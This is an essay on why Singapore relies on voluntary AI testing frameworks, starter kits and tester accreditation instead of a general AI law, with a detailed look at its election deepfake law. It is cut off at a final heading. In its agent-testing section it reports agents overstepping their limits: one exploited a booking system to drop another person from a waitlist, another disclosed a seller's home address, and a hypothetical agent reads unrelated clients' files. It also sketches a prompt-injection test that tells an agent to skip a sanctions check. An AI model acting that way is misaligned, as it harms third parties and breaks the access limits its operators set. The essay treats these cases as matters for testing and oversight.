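# Why Singapore prefers voluntary AI testing to an AI law

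## What does Singapore use in place of an AI law?

Singapore's government publishes voluntary frameworks for AI and gives companies tools to test their own AI systems, instead of regulating AI through a general law that covers all sectors. The frameworks are guidance, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. Ordinary statutes on matters such as data protection and cybersecurity also apply to AI, and Parliament has added a few narrow laws against particular harms. The European Union, by contrast, has had a general AI law since 2024. Chee (2026) explains in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* that the EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, bans those at the highest level, and, from late 2027, will require high-risk systems to keep activity logs and be accurate and robust.

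Singapore's position has hardly changed in two years. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge, said in a May 2024 speech, abridged in The Business Times as *Shaping robust governance of AI* (2024), that the government had "no immediate plans" for an overarching AI law. Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, described the position in the same words in August 2026. According to Lim's *Assurance as Infrastructure*, the idea is that trust which a company can demonstrate serves some of the purposes of a comprehensive statute. Producing such trust is usually called AI assurance, which means testing and documenting an AI system so that others have grounds to rely on it.

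### Who runs the system

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), called the Ministry of Communications and Information until 2024, sets AI policy. Josephine Teo heads the ministry, and its ministers answer for AI policy in Parliament. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is part of MDDI, writes most of the guidance. IMDA both promotes and regulates the digital industry, two jobs that many countries keep separate.

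The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA that works on AI testing standards with the private sector. It supports the government's testing software, runs trials with companies and accredits testing firms. The Singapore AI Safety Institute handles the scientific side, testing AI models for safety risks. The government gave that role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, in 2024. No AI law gives these bodies powers, so none of them can order a company to test a system simply because it contains AI.

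### The frameworks, from 2019 to 2026

The government released its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and revised it in 2020. The framework set out good practice for what officials now call traditional AI, meaning models that make predictions from historical data, such as a decision tree that scores loan applicants.

AI Verify turned principles of this kind into checks a company could run. Its testing framework covers how a company manages its AI, and its software toolkit provides standardised technical tests. Companies have used it to look for unfairness and bias. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* has tables matching AI Verify's checks to the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can use one set of checks toward several standards. Teo herself called AI Verify "by no means a perfect tool". In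 2024 the government added Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other media. Moonshot offers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

The broadest of the documents is the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), published in May of that year. It has nine dimensions:

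1. Accountability: model developers, cloud providers and the companies that deploy applications should divide responsibility in advance, according to how much control each one has. Indemnities, insurance and updated liability law could cover what this leaves over.
2. Data: policymakers should explain how personal data law applies to training, and should bring copyright owners and developers together to talk.
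3. Trusted development and deployment: companies should adopt common safety practices, evaluate their models and disclose what they did.
4. Incident reporting: developers should open channels through which outsiders can report flaws, and should have procedures for notifying people when something goes wrong.
5. Testing and assurance: outside firms should test AI systems to common standards.
6. Security: developers should adapt existing information security to new kinds of attack on models, for instance with filters that catch malicious prompts.
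7. Content provenance: watermarks and cryptographic records should help people tell where a picture or text came from.
8. Safety and alignment research: governments and laboratories should invest more in making models follow human intentions and values.
9. AI for public good: the state should widen access to AI, improve its use in public services and retrain workers.

Under the third dimension, disclosure works like a food label. A developer would disclose its training data sources, training infrastructure, evaluation results and safety measures, along with the model's known risks, its intended use and how users' data is handled. The Foundation leaves the level of detail open because companies have trade secrets to protect. It suggests that the industry agree on a baseline, or that governments help it do so.

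The Foundation wanted more than a label for the most advanced models. It wrote that models with implications for national security or society at large will need "greater transparency to government", and that there is "space for policymakers to define the model risk thresholds" above which extra oversight would apply. The passage contains no threshold, no agency to receive the disclosures and no description of the oversight. It still matters because it means Singapore's main voluntary framework has, since 2024, accepted that voluntary practice might not be enough to govern some models. Similarly, the section on incidents describes the EU's duty to report serious incidents within 15 days as a reference point but does not propose one for Singapore.

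The approach depends on benchmarking and red teaming, which the Foundation wrote in the same document "still fall far short" of a robust assessment of a model's performance and safety. In October 2023 it had already worked with IMDA on a partial remedy, a catalogue of evaluations with a recommended minimum set for developers of large language models to run before release. The evaluations covered robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic output and data governance.

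In January 2026 the government launched a framework for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools under limited human supervision. Its main recommendations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, are that companies limit how freely an agent can act and which tools and data it can reach, and set the points at which a person must approve the next step. Companies should also add technical controls, such as baseline tests and a list of permitted services, train the people who use the agent, and tell them what it does. IMDA updated the framework in May 2026 with case studies from companies.

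Cai Yinzhou, a member of Parliament, asked the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) in August 2026 what standard of care applies to companies that deploy AI agents, and whether it would make any requirements mandatory where the consequences of failure are high. The ministry replied that companies should set up oversight roles, keep humans meaningfully accountable and match their controls to the risk (MDDI, 2026). It referred him to an answer it had given in July for the question about mandatory rules. The reply describes what organisations "should" do and does not set a legal standard of care. In October Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state at the ministry, told Parliament that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for agents, as CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports.

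The newest framework is for consumers. In July 2026 IMDA published transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots. Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026) calls them an "infocard" standard, a name that suggests they developed from the food label of 2024.

### What the 2025 pilot found

Most published work on AI testing concerns the underlying model. But a hospital or a bank runs an application that connects the model to local data, older software and office procedures, and any of these connections can fail. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how people test such applications in practice.

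They matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and from ten industries. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. A human stayed in the loop in twelve cases. The tasks included summarising documents, extracting data, translating, answering customers and writing code.

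Deciding what to test took effort, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Most deployers cared about accuracy and robustness, compliance with industry rules, and harmful content. They seldom used ready-made benchmarks, except to check the content of public-facing applications. They built test data for each use, and many added red teaming or simulations of rare cases. They relied mostly on human reviewers and other language models to score the results. The Foundation concluded that human scoring alone will not scale, and that model judges need careful design and calibration against human judgement. It also advised testers to inspect an application's intermediate steps as well as its output, and said this was necessary for agents.

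In the 2024 framework, the Foundation had hoped for standardised tests whose results people could compare across models. The pilot's findings fit poorly with that hope, because the useful tests were mostly the ones that fitted a single application. When two companies each write their own tests, a customer can't easily compare the results. Participants noticed this problem and asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for an accreditation scheme.

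The pilot is modest evidence. Its seventeen volunteers were a small and probably careful group. The Foundation's summary of the results describes methods but gives no failure rates, so the pilot supports only the claim that companies can test real applications with a good deal of expert labour. It was not designed to show whether the tested applications then did less harm than untested ones, and it was too small to do so.

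In July 2025 IMDA announced a successor to the pilot, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which took in AI agents and risks such as data leakage (Siew, 2025, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*). In January 2026 IMDA published its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines for applications built on large language models. IMDA based it on lessons from the pilot and consultation with more than 60 companies. It covers five risks: invented or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts that attackers write to defeat the safeguards.

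### Testing an agent in four steps

On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a second starter kit that extended this guidance to AI agents. More than 20 companies took part in the consultation, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms operator Singtel, and the AI Safety Institute also contributed. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then monitor and retest.

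Suppose a bank wants an agent to open accounts for new business clients. The agent reads the client's documents, looks up the company's directors, checks their names against sanctions lists and creates the account. This bank is invented, but the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI systems in the real world* mentions a talk by OCBC, a Singapore bank, about its own system for taking on clients.

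The bank's staff start by identifying what could go wrong. The risks from the January kit still apply, since the agent might invent a director or reveal one client's data to another. But an agent can also do harm through the actions it takes. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia that, while booking a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. Another, Meta's Muse, gave a buyer the home address of a seller in Canada and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. The bank's agent might similarly clear a stuck application by overwriting another client's record. Under the January framework, the bank would reduce this risk before testing, for example by giving the agent read-only access to existing records and having an employee approve each new account.

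The staff then test the agent. Like the pilot participants, they don't have the right test data to hand, so they write fictitious applications. Some have no problems, some lack a document, and one names a director who is on a sanctions list. Another contains a hidden instruction to skip the sanctions check, an attack known as prompt injection. The staff run all of these in a copy of the bank's systems. According to Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI*, the agentic framework recommends realistic environments, varied data, and separate tests for single agents and for groups of agents that work together.

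The third step differs most from testing a chatbot, because the staff check how the agent reached its outcome as well as whether the outcome was right. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026), the kit covers the tools the agent used, the information it opened, the decisions it made on the way, any mistaken or unauthorised actions, whether it respected permissions and whether the safeguards worked. For example, an agent might correctly turn away the sanctioned director but read the files of forty unrelated clients first. Its answer would be right, so the staff would find the fault only by reading the logs.

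After launch, the bank can limit the agent to one group of users or a few tools at first and widen access later. It can also monitor the agent closely enough for staff to step in while it is working, and audit it at regular intervals. The bank has to retest the agent when the underlying model changes, because test results from January don't cover a new model that the supplier switches to in March.

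### What accreditation certifies

A bank that lacks the skills to test its AI can hire a testing firm, and since October 2026 it has been able to choose an accredited one. Teo had announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May. Ng named the first five firms on the day he launched the agent kit: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts one year, and firms must then apply to renew it.

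The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* defines the certificate as recognition that a testing firm has shown it is competent to assess AI systems within a specific, documented scope. The Foundation examines the firm's technical methods against guidelines such as the January starter kit. It also reviews the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. It charges no fee. Ng added that accreditation does not qualify a firm to test every type of system.

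The Foundation also does not vouch for the systems that these firms test. It warns buyers that an assessment does not cover emergent risks, differences in deployment, later changes to the system or risks from integration with third-party systems. The last exclusion is a large one for agents. The trouble at the Australian gym, for example, arose between one party's agent and another party's booking software.

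The Foundation also accredits testers that belong to it and advise it, which raises a question about their independence. In 2024 it called independence "key" to objective results. Resaro, which it has now accredited, was a member by that year and helped to validate the Foundation's Moonshot toolkit. Resaro's co-chief executive also praised the agentic framework in the government's own announcement. None of this implies that Resaro tests badly. The Foundation describes the supply of technical testing as "nascent", and the same few firms will turn up everywhere in a market that small.

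### What no step supplies

The starter kit sets no rules, so the bank could have skipped all four steps without breaking any. The frameworks and kits don't require a company to test an agent at any point. If the bank had tested and found the forty opened files, neither kit would have required it to publish the result or tell IMDA. The food label and incident reporting are also only recommendations. IMDA can't fine a company for ignoring its guidance on agents.

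A real bank also answers to the financial regulator and to data protection law, and the opened files might well get it into trouble under either. But those duties come from being a bank and holding personal data, so a company in a less regulated industry would have fewer of them. Lim expects some of the voluntary guidance to become mandatory in practice as government buyers, insurers and corporate customers start asking for proof of testing. He notes that some contracts and regulated settings already require it. Where nobody asks for proof, a company can deploy an untested agent without telling anyone, and IMDA cannot reliably tell how many have done so.

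## Why does the government prefer voluntary testing to legislation?

In June 2023, Lee Wan Sie, IMDA's director for trusted AI and data, told CNBC, "We are currently not looking at regulating AI" (*Singapore is not looking to regulate A.I. just yet*). She said IMDA wanted to learn how companies were using AI before deciding whether to do more, and that regulation might come later.

In April 2023, the MP He Ting Ru asked which areas of AI the government would regulate first, and when. MCI, as MDDI was then called, listed the voluntary tools and promised to keep reviewing the technology and the government's approach to it, but gave no area or date. In a second reply, in May, the ministry said it would update its measures "where necessary and useful". In July, another MP, Tin Pei Ling, asked whether Singapore needed a new body to regulate AI, and the ministry again cited its existing guidelines.

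In the *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0*, published in December 2023, the government promised a "pro-innovation" regulatory environment with appropriate guardrails, using measures ranging from regulation to voluntary guidelines. It also undertook to consider updating laws. Josephine Teo gave the fullest spoken defence of the policy in May 2024, and the civil service journal Ethos published a written version in January 2025. Ethos' *Governing AI* (2025) says the government will keep assessing whether it needs a law covering all of AI. Officials have therefore argued only that a general law would be premature, not that it would be wrong. They have given six main reasons.

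### AI has too many uses for one rule

In a July 2023 reply, MCI described AI as a general-purpose technology used in many ways across many sectors, and concluded that it could not regulate all of these uses in the same way or anticipate every risk. In NAIS 2.0, the government compared AI that improves a video game with AI that helps a manager choose whom to hire. A rule strict enough for hiring would be unreasonably strict for the game.

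This is a good argument against a uniform rule, but a general law can set different rules for different uses. The EU's Act classifies software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and leaves most video games alone. Carol Soon and Beverly Tan, of the Institute of Policy Studies in Singapore, recommended a similar system of tiers in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They pointed out that Singapore's framework refers to a risk-based approach without defining the levels of risk, so companies decide whether their own systems are risky. They suggested baseline legal requirements for high-risk systems and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

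When he launched the strategy, Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, argued that licensing only AI systems proven to cause no harm would probably stifle innovation (*Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, 2023). He may well be right, but Soon and Tan had proposed a much less strict law. The government wrote in NAIS 2.0 that its own interventions should be "risk-based, tiered", so it accepts the principle but disagrees with them about whether to put the tiers in a statute.

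The argument about unforeseen risks is harder to answer. A legislator listing high-risk uses in 2023 could easily have left out AI agents, and IMDA can revise guidance faster than Parliament can revise a statute. It updated its framework for agents four months after launching it. But some legal duties don't depend on foresight. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, is most useful when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. The argument therefore counts against detailed rules much more than against broad ones.

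### Regulators need experience first

Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong told a Bloomberg audience in November 2023 that Singapore had to gain experience with AI and understand its pitfalls to regulate it well (Goh, 2023, *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience, understand pitfalls*). He admitted that his government, like most, knew no more about AI than the industry did. Lee Wan Sie similarly told CNBC that a regulator has to know how to enforce a rule before imposing it.

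In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Teo compared AI with the first mass-market cars, which companies sold before anyone understood all the risks or knew which measures would reduce them. Seatbelts, speed limits and airbags came later, and she expected research to give future AI laws a similar basis in evidence. The government also wanted officials to learn by using AI themselves. More than 65,000 public officers were using a secure version of generative AI by November 2024, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at Financial Times Future of AI Summit* (2024).

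Waiting to regulate can cause harm, and Wong himself gave the best example. He said governments had largely left social media alone, and everyone was now dealing with the resulting cyberbullying, misinformation and harm to young people's mental health. He concluded that AI needs guardrails, but he still thought strict regulation was premature. The comparison with cars is awkward for the same reason, since people died on the roads while governments were learning.

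The officials also never said how much experience would be enough. Since Lee Wan Sie's interview, IMDA has run a pilot and published two testing kits, and the first testing firms have been accredited. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that Teo was still studying those safeguards in October 2026. Without a criterion for when the learning phase is over, the same argument could justify delaying legislation indefinitely.

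IMDA learns mostly from companies that volunteer, and careless companies are less likely to volunteer. A law that required incident reports would provide information about careless companies too. IMDA is also responsible for promoting the industry whose conduct it studies. *Governing Intelligence*, an academic analysis completed in 2024, identifies consensus-building, particularly between government and industry, as a characteristic of Singapore's approach. An agency that depends on goodwill may be slow to conclude that its partners need compulsory rules. This is an inference from IMDA's two roles, and it doesn't show that the conflict has changed any particular decision.

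Keeping the two roles together has some merit. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, told CNBC that policymakers' ideas about AI often differ from what businesses do with it, and that working together helps close the gap. DataRobot was itself a member of the AI Verify Foundation by 2024. Still, an agency with no ties to industry would probably find it harder to get access to a bank to observe a test.

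Vietnam, by contrast, has passed an AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, which took effect on 1 March 2026. It gives companies 12 months to make existing systems comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, as Kashyap explains in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (2026). Two days before the law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium, saying that companies needed more time to comply.

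Vietnam's example weakens the claim that a government must finish learning before it legislates, because a grace period lets officials learn between passing a law and enforcing it fully. The grace period also gives companies a date to prepare for, which Singapore's companies don't have. But existing systems need not comply until March 2027 at the earliest, so there is little evidence yet on whether Vietnam's officials can enforce the law competently or whether it will drive companies away. If enforcement goes badly, the case for Singapore's caution will be stronger.

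### Testing standards are immature

In November 2023, MCI replied to See Jinli Jean that technical standards for responsible AI were "nascent". The ministry, now MDDI, gave almost the same answer in February 2026. After Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, and how the ministry would audit models for compliance with its own framework. MDDI did not address audits, but replied that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing" and that it would update its policies as they matured.

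If the law requires an AI system to pass a test, the test has to measure the right thing. Otherwise a harmful system can pass, and its maker can cite the result when someone complains. The 2025 pilot gave some grounds for this concern, since participants mostly had to build a separate test for each application.

The best evidence for Singapore's view comes from the EU. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because, Kashyap writes, the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. If Singapore had copied the Act in 2024, it would probably have had to postpone the same duties.

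However, the postponement doesn't show that the EU should have waited to legislate. A law can help produce the standards it needs by giving the people who write them a deadline and companies a strong reason to take part. Voluntary frameworks create weaker demand for standards. This argument is an inference, and the EU's delay shows its limits, since a deadline can bring experts together but can't make an unsolved measurement problem easy.

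Kashyap's point is more damaging to Singapore's argument, though he addresses governments across the region. He accepts there is a case for deferring AI laws, but thinks governments can already require institutions that use AI to get test documentation from their suppliers and to take responsibility when a system changes or fails. He also wants these institutions to run their own tests, because a supplier's tests on English text don't measure how well a model processes Thai medical notes. A hospital could meet these duties without an agreed pass mark, but it would need to record what it had tested, what it had found and who was answerable.

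The government's own progress on testing makes it harder to argue that the tests are too immature for legislation. If they are good enough for accredited firms to sell, they seem mature enough for a law that only requires companies to test. If they are too immature for that, customers should be wary of voluntary results too. Officials could reply that mistakes in guidance are easier to undo, because IMDA can withdraw a bad test quickly, while companies may have built whole departments around one required by law. That is a good objection to a compulsory pass mark, but a much weaker one to a duty to run suitable tests and keep the records.

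### Existing law already covers many harms

The first reason Teo gave for having no AI law, in a May 2024 speech, was that much of the harm AI can do is already illegal. Singapore's laws on online falsehoods and its fair employment rules apply whether or not AI is involved. Where there is a gap, she said, it is sometimes more efficient to amend an existing law, as when the government made it a specific offence to threaten to distribute intimate images, including deepfakes. When asked at the Financial Times summit that November whether Singapore needed new laws for such risks, she answered "yes and no", and gave elections as a case where it did.

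She also conceded the main weakness of relying on existing law, saying in May that dealing with the harmful effects of AI is quite different from preventing them through proper design. Most of the laws she cited apply once someone has done something wrong, while a duty to test would apply earlier.

People may also struggle to use the laws that exist. In 2023, See Jinli Jean asked for a channel for consumers to report irresponsible uses of AI. The ministry referred people to the manpower ministry or an employment body for complaints about discrimination, and to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, for complaints about banks and insurers. But a job applicant has to suspect that software rejected her unfairly before she can complain. Soon and Tan argued that Singapore should consider giving people in her position a legal right to challenge the decision and seek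 redress.

Existing law works best in finance, where MAS can set a deadline for better AI oversight without a general AI law. MAS reviewed how selected banks managed AI in 2024 and published good practices. It cannot fine a bank for departing from them, Kashyap notes, but it licenses and inspects banks, so it can check whether they follow the guidance and examine more closely those that don't. In November 2026 MAS issued guidelines on managing AI risk. It expects firms to meet them by 7 October 2027, according to Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026).

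Kashyap thinks the same approach could work for private hospitals. The approach depends on a regulator that already licenses the company and can inspect it. A start-up that sells hiring software to employers has no regulator comparable to MAS, and a general law would make the most difference to companies like this.

### Trust brings adoption

The government treats safety as a condition for the spread of AI. Teo warned in July 2024 that if nobody reduces the risks, people may stop supporting AI, and a pushback could one day halt innovation (The Edge Malaysia, *Singapore announces efforts to further strengthen AI governance*, 2024). Testing is supposed to prevent this by giving customers evidence that a product works.

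Teo partly supported the first half of this reasoning in May 2024, when she said that many employers in Singapore did not yet intend to use AI for recruitment, mostly because they feared biased outcomes. But distrust is only one obstacle. She told the Financial Times audience that companies won't keep investing in AI unless they can make a business case for it. The government's May 2026 strategy document, *NAIS update*, says that most businesses adopting AI are still experimenting and that relatively few have seen returns across the whole enterprise. The cause could just as easily be cost or a lack of skills as a lack of trust.

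The second half of the argument, that voluntary testing builds trust, is weaker because companies have too little incentive to test. Soon and Tan observed that organisations face no consequences for ignoring the guidelines. A company bears the whole cost of testing, but part of the harm from a bad system falls on other people, so the company will tend to test less than the public would want.

Companies that do test can also choose what to reveal. The ministry told See Jinli Jean that AI Verify lets companies demonstrate their systems' performance by sharing test reports, but it left the decision to share to them. Suppose ten companies sell software that ranks job applicants. Six test it for bias, and the two that find bias don't share their reports. Employers see four good reports and can't tell which of the other six companies found bias and which never tested.

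In theory, customers could solve this by assuming that any company that doesn't publish its test results did badly. Companies with good results would publish them to avoid suspicion, followed by those with middling results, until only the worst stayed silent. But customers would have to know that the tests exist, understand the reports and be willing to buy elsewhere. Large banks may manage this, but most ordinary chatbot users won't, which is one reason for a simple label on AI apps. Singapore chose to make its label voluntary too, as Goh Ruoxue (2026) reports in *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps*.

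Testing may build trust, but that is not a reason to make it voluntary. People trust cars partly because the law requires brakes and seatbelts. Teo said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's to win people's confidence (Lee Li Ying, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Aviation safety is largely compulsory. The case for voluntary testing has to rest on another argument, such as that compulsory tests would come too early or cost small companies too much. Soon and Tan warned that smaller firms might be unwilling or unable to comply with stringent rules.

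### A small economy needs rules that match those abroad

Singapore depends on foreign companies and markets, and its officials want its rules to fit with other countries'. Teo told Parliament in November 2023 that international alignment gives businesses and citizens more certainty. MCI's *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023) cites the matching of AI Verify to NIST's risk framework as an example of this alignment. Wong said that every leading city wants to be an AI hub and that Singapore cannot compete on size or money, so it has to offer talent, connectivity and a trusted environment.

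A separate national law could add another set of requirements for companies that already face several. A company selling in Europe, for example, has to follow the EU's AI Act whatever Singapore does. Voluntary tests are easier than a law to match to foreign rules.

In July 2024 Teo said the future looked "messy" without an internationally agreed framework for AI governance, as Kok reported in *Singapore minister says future without international AI framework 'messy'* (2024). She was talking about rules between countries, so the remark is not an argument against domestic laws. In the same interview she said Singapore needed specific laws against deepfakes during elections.

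Small countries may also find it hard to enforce rules against developers overseas. Ethos stressed that any regulation must be practical and enforceable. Kashyap proposes putting the duty on the local user instead. A regulator can hold a bank or hospital in its own country responsible for checking the model it chose. MAS already supervises banks in roughly this way, so a country's small size doesn't rule out compulsory testing.

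In 2023, many of the foreign AI rules that Singapore might have matched were voluntary, including the NIST framework. Since then, the EU and Vietnam have brought AI laws into force, and Malaysia's digital minister told Parliament in October 2026 that the government would introduce an AI bill early in 2027. If enough of Singapore's partners require testing by law, the aim of matching their rules will become a reason for Singapore to require it too.

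## When does Singapore legislate on AI after all?

Josephine Teo announced an update to the national AI strategy on 20 May 2026, which MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) summarises. In the full document, the Singapore government wrote that it would not hesitate to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". It also said it had found it useful to test its assumptions first through voluntary frameworks, training and sector-specific guidance. It was also assessing the need for "horizontal AI legislation", meaning a general AI law.

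This is close to what the ministry said in May 2023, when it promised to update its measures "where necessary and useful". A company can't tell from either phrase when to expect a law. Alex Yeo, an MP, therefore asked in July 2026 which risk factors or thresholds would justify regulating a high-risk use of AI. MDDI (2026) named three factors: how people deploy the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. It added that if existing measures are inadequate "and a suitable response can be designed", the government will put that response in place in good time.

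Yeo had asked for thresholds, but these are only factors for officials to weigh. The ministry did not say how serious a harm must be, or who decides that existing measures have failed. The condition could also mean that a serious harm, poorly covered by existing law, gets no new law because officials can't work out what to require. On that reading, a legal duty to test AI could have to wait until testing standards mature.

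### The election deepfake law

MDDI gave Yeo the example of faked material about election candidates, a harm that Singapore did legislate against. The government introduced the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill on 9 September 2024, and Parliament passed it on 15 October, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Measures against Digitally Manipulated Content and Deepfakes during Elections*. It took effect on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024) entered into force*.

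The text of the Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) adds the same offence to the statutes on parliamentary and presidential elections. It has six elements:

1. A person publishes content in Singapore during the election period, or causes someone else to publish it.
2. The content is or includes online election advertising about that election.
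3. The person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that it is election advertising.
4. The advertising contains sound, images or video of a candidate saying or doing something.
5. The candidate did not say or do it, but the fake is realistic enough that some members of the public would probably, and reasonably, believe it.
6. Someone made the fake wholly or partly from digitally generated or manipulated content.

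According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, election advertising here means material that people can reasonably regard as intended to help or harm a party's or candidate's chances.

The Bill's illustrations show that a small edit can be enough. In one, a candidate says "I do not support tax increases" and an advertisement drops the "not". In another, an editor inserts a long pause between two sentences. In a third, a candidate who promised public housing on a piece of vacant land appears to make the same speech at a temple. The last two edits leave the candidate's words unchanged and alter only the timing or the setting.

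The Bill mentions generative AI only as one example of digital means. The offence also covers Photoshop, dubbing and splicing, according to Baker McKenzie, so a person can commit it without using AI. It applies to those who publish a fake and does not require the company whose model produced it to test the model.

The ban runs from the writ, the document that formally starts an election, until the polls close. Before nominations end, it protects only people who have paid their election deposit and agreed to let the Returning Officer, the official who runs the election, publish their names. After that, it protects the nominated candidates. The ban does not cover a fake posted a month before the writ, but anyone who reposts it during the campaign can commit the offence. Private messages between individuals and election news from authorised news agencies are exempt. An accused person has a defence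 if he can prove he did not know the material was false and had no reason to think so.

The Returning Officer can order individuals and social media services to correct or remove the material, and can have internet providers block access to it during the election period. Candidates can ask for such an order, but knowingly making a false declaration in the request is an offence under election law.

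Publishing a banned fake carries a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. An individual who ignores an order without a reasonable excuse faces the same maximum, while a social media company faces a fine of up to S$1 million. A platform that takes a fake down when ordered to does not risk the larger fine.

The ban first applied to a general election in 2025, as *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025* (Chelvan and Chan, 2025) reported before the vote. It is unclear whether the Returning Officer ordered anyone to remove a fake during the campaign or whether anyone was prosecuted. When MDDI cited the law to Yeo a year later, it described the law's purpose but gave no results.

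### Why this harm got a law

The first factor, deployment, counts strongly in favour of a law here. The person who posts a fake video of a candidate may be an anonymous stranger with no product to sell. Such a person has no reason to use AI Verify or the starter kits, which are for companies that want customers to trust them. Testing by the company that made the video software might prevent some fakes, but not videos spliced by hand.

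The harm is also hard to undo. A company can reconsider a loan application it wrongly rejected, but voters who believed a fake video on polling day can't vote again. On the day the law took effect, Teo wrote that deepfakes and "cheapfakes" (cruder edits) could affect the fairness of elections (The Star, *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads*, 2025).

Existing measures left a narrow gap. Singapore already had laws against online falsehoods, and the Returning Officer could order the correction of some unlawful election advertising, but election law had no specific ban on realistic fakes of candidates. A law about false statements is also awkward to apply to a video in which every word is genuine, which may be one reason for the illustrations about the pause and the temple.

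The condition about a suitable response was easy to meet. The law protects a short list of named people for a few weeks, and an official with experience of election advertising enforces it. The court asks what an ordinary person would reasonably believe, so the law doesn't depend on a technical standard.

Labelling concerns much of the same technology as the election law. In August 2026 Yeo asked whether the government would require labels on AI-generated or manipulated content, as the EU does. MDDI (2026) replied that it would follow how watermarking and digital records of origin mature, and "assess if they should be mandated". It pointed out that designated social media services and app stores already have to reduce their users' exposure to harmful content, including content made by AI. A general labelling rule would have to work for every picture and on every platform, with marks that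 people can often strip out. The election law did not have to meet these demands, so the two cases seem to differ mostly in how easy the rule was to write.

The three factors fit the election law well, but MDDI described them to Yeo nearly two years after the Bill reached Parliament and used that law as its example. The fit is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence that the factors would predict the next law. The factors also leave out politics, which may have helped the law's chances because the people it protects most directly are politicians.

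The law is evidence against the criticism that Singapore's government waits for a disaster before it acts. Parliament passed this ban before the general election it was meant to protect, because it was concerned about what might happen.

### The other statutes the government cites

In October 2025, MDDI (2025) divided the law into two groups when answering a question from Andre Low about AI agents. Broad statutes, such as those on personal data, broadcasting and fairness at work, cover many AI risks. "Targeted interventions" deal with specific risks, and the ministry's examples were the election law and the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill.

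These statutes are at different stages. The police can already use the Online Criminal Harms Act to prevent and disrupt scams, including those that use AI. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill was "upcoming" when MDDI cited it in October 2025. In the same reply, the ministry listed the Workplace Fairness Act among the laws that cover AI risks, but in July 2026 it described that Act as "upcoming". Once in force, the Act will require employers to follow fair and merit-based practices whether or not they use AI.

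The delay matters for the third factor, because nobody can judge how well the Workplace Fairness Act controls hiring software until the Act applies. In May 2026, Patrick Tay, an MP, asked the manpower minister to consider binding safeguards for AI in employment, including risk assessments, human oversight, a right to know when employers use AI, and penalties. The Ministry of Manpower replied in its *Written Answer to PQ on Strengthening Safeguards for Employment-Related AI* (2026) that the EU and the US had legislated while Britain and Australia had issued non-binding guidelines, and that it was unclear how effective these measures were. The ministry was studying the matter with employers and unions before choosing an approach.

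That is a fair reason not to copy the EU, but the ministry's doubt applies to the non-binding guidelines too. If nobody knows which approach works, the evidence doesn't favour the voluntary one. Singapore has the voluntary approach because it came first, and some of the harm from waiting falls on job applicants whom software rejects in the meantime. The ministry could answer that a new AI rule on top of an employment law that has not started would confuse employers, which is reasonable if the Act starts soon.

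### Guidelines from a regulator that grants licences

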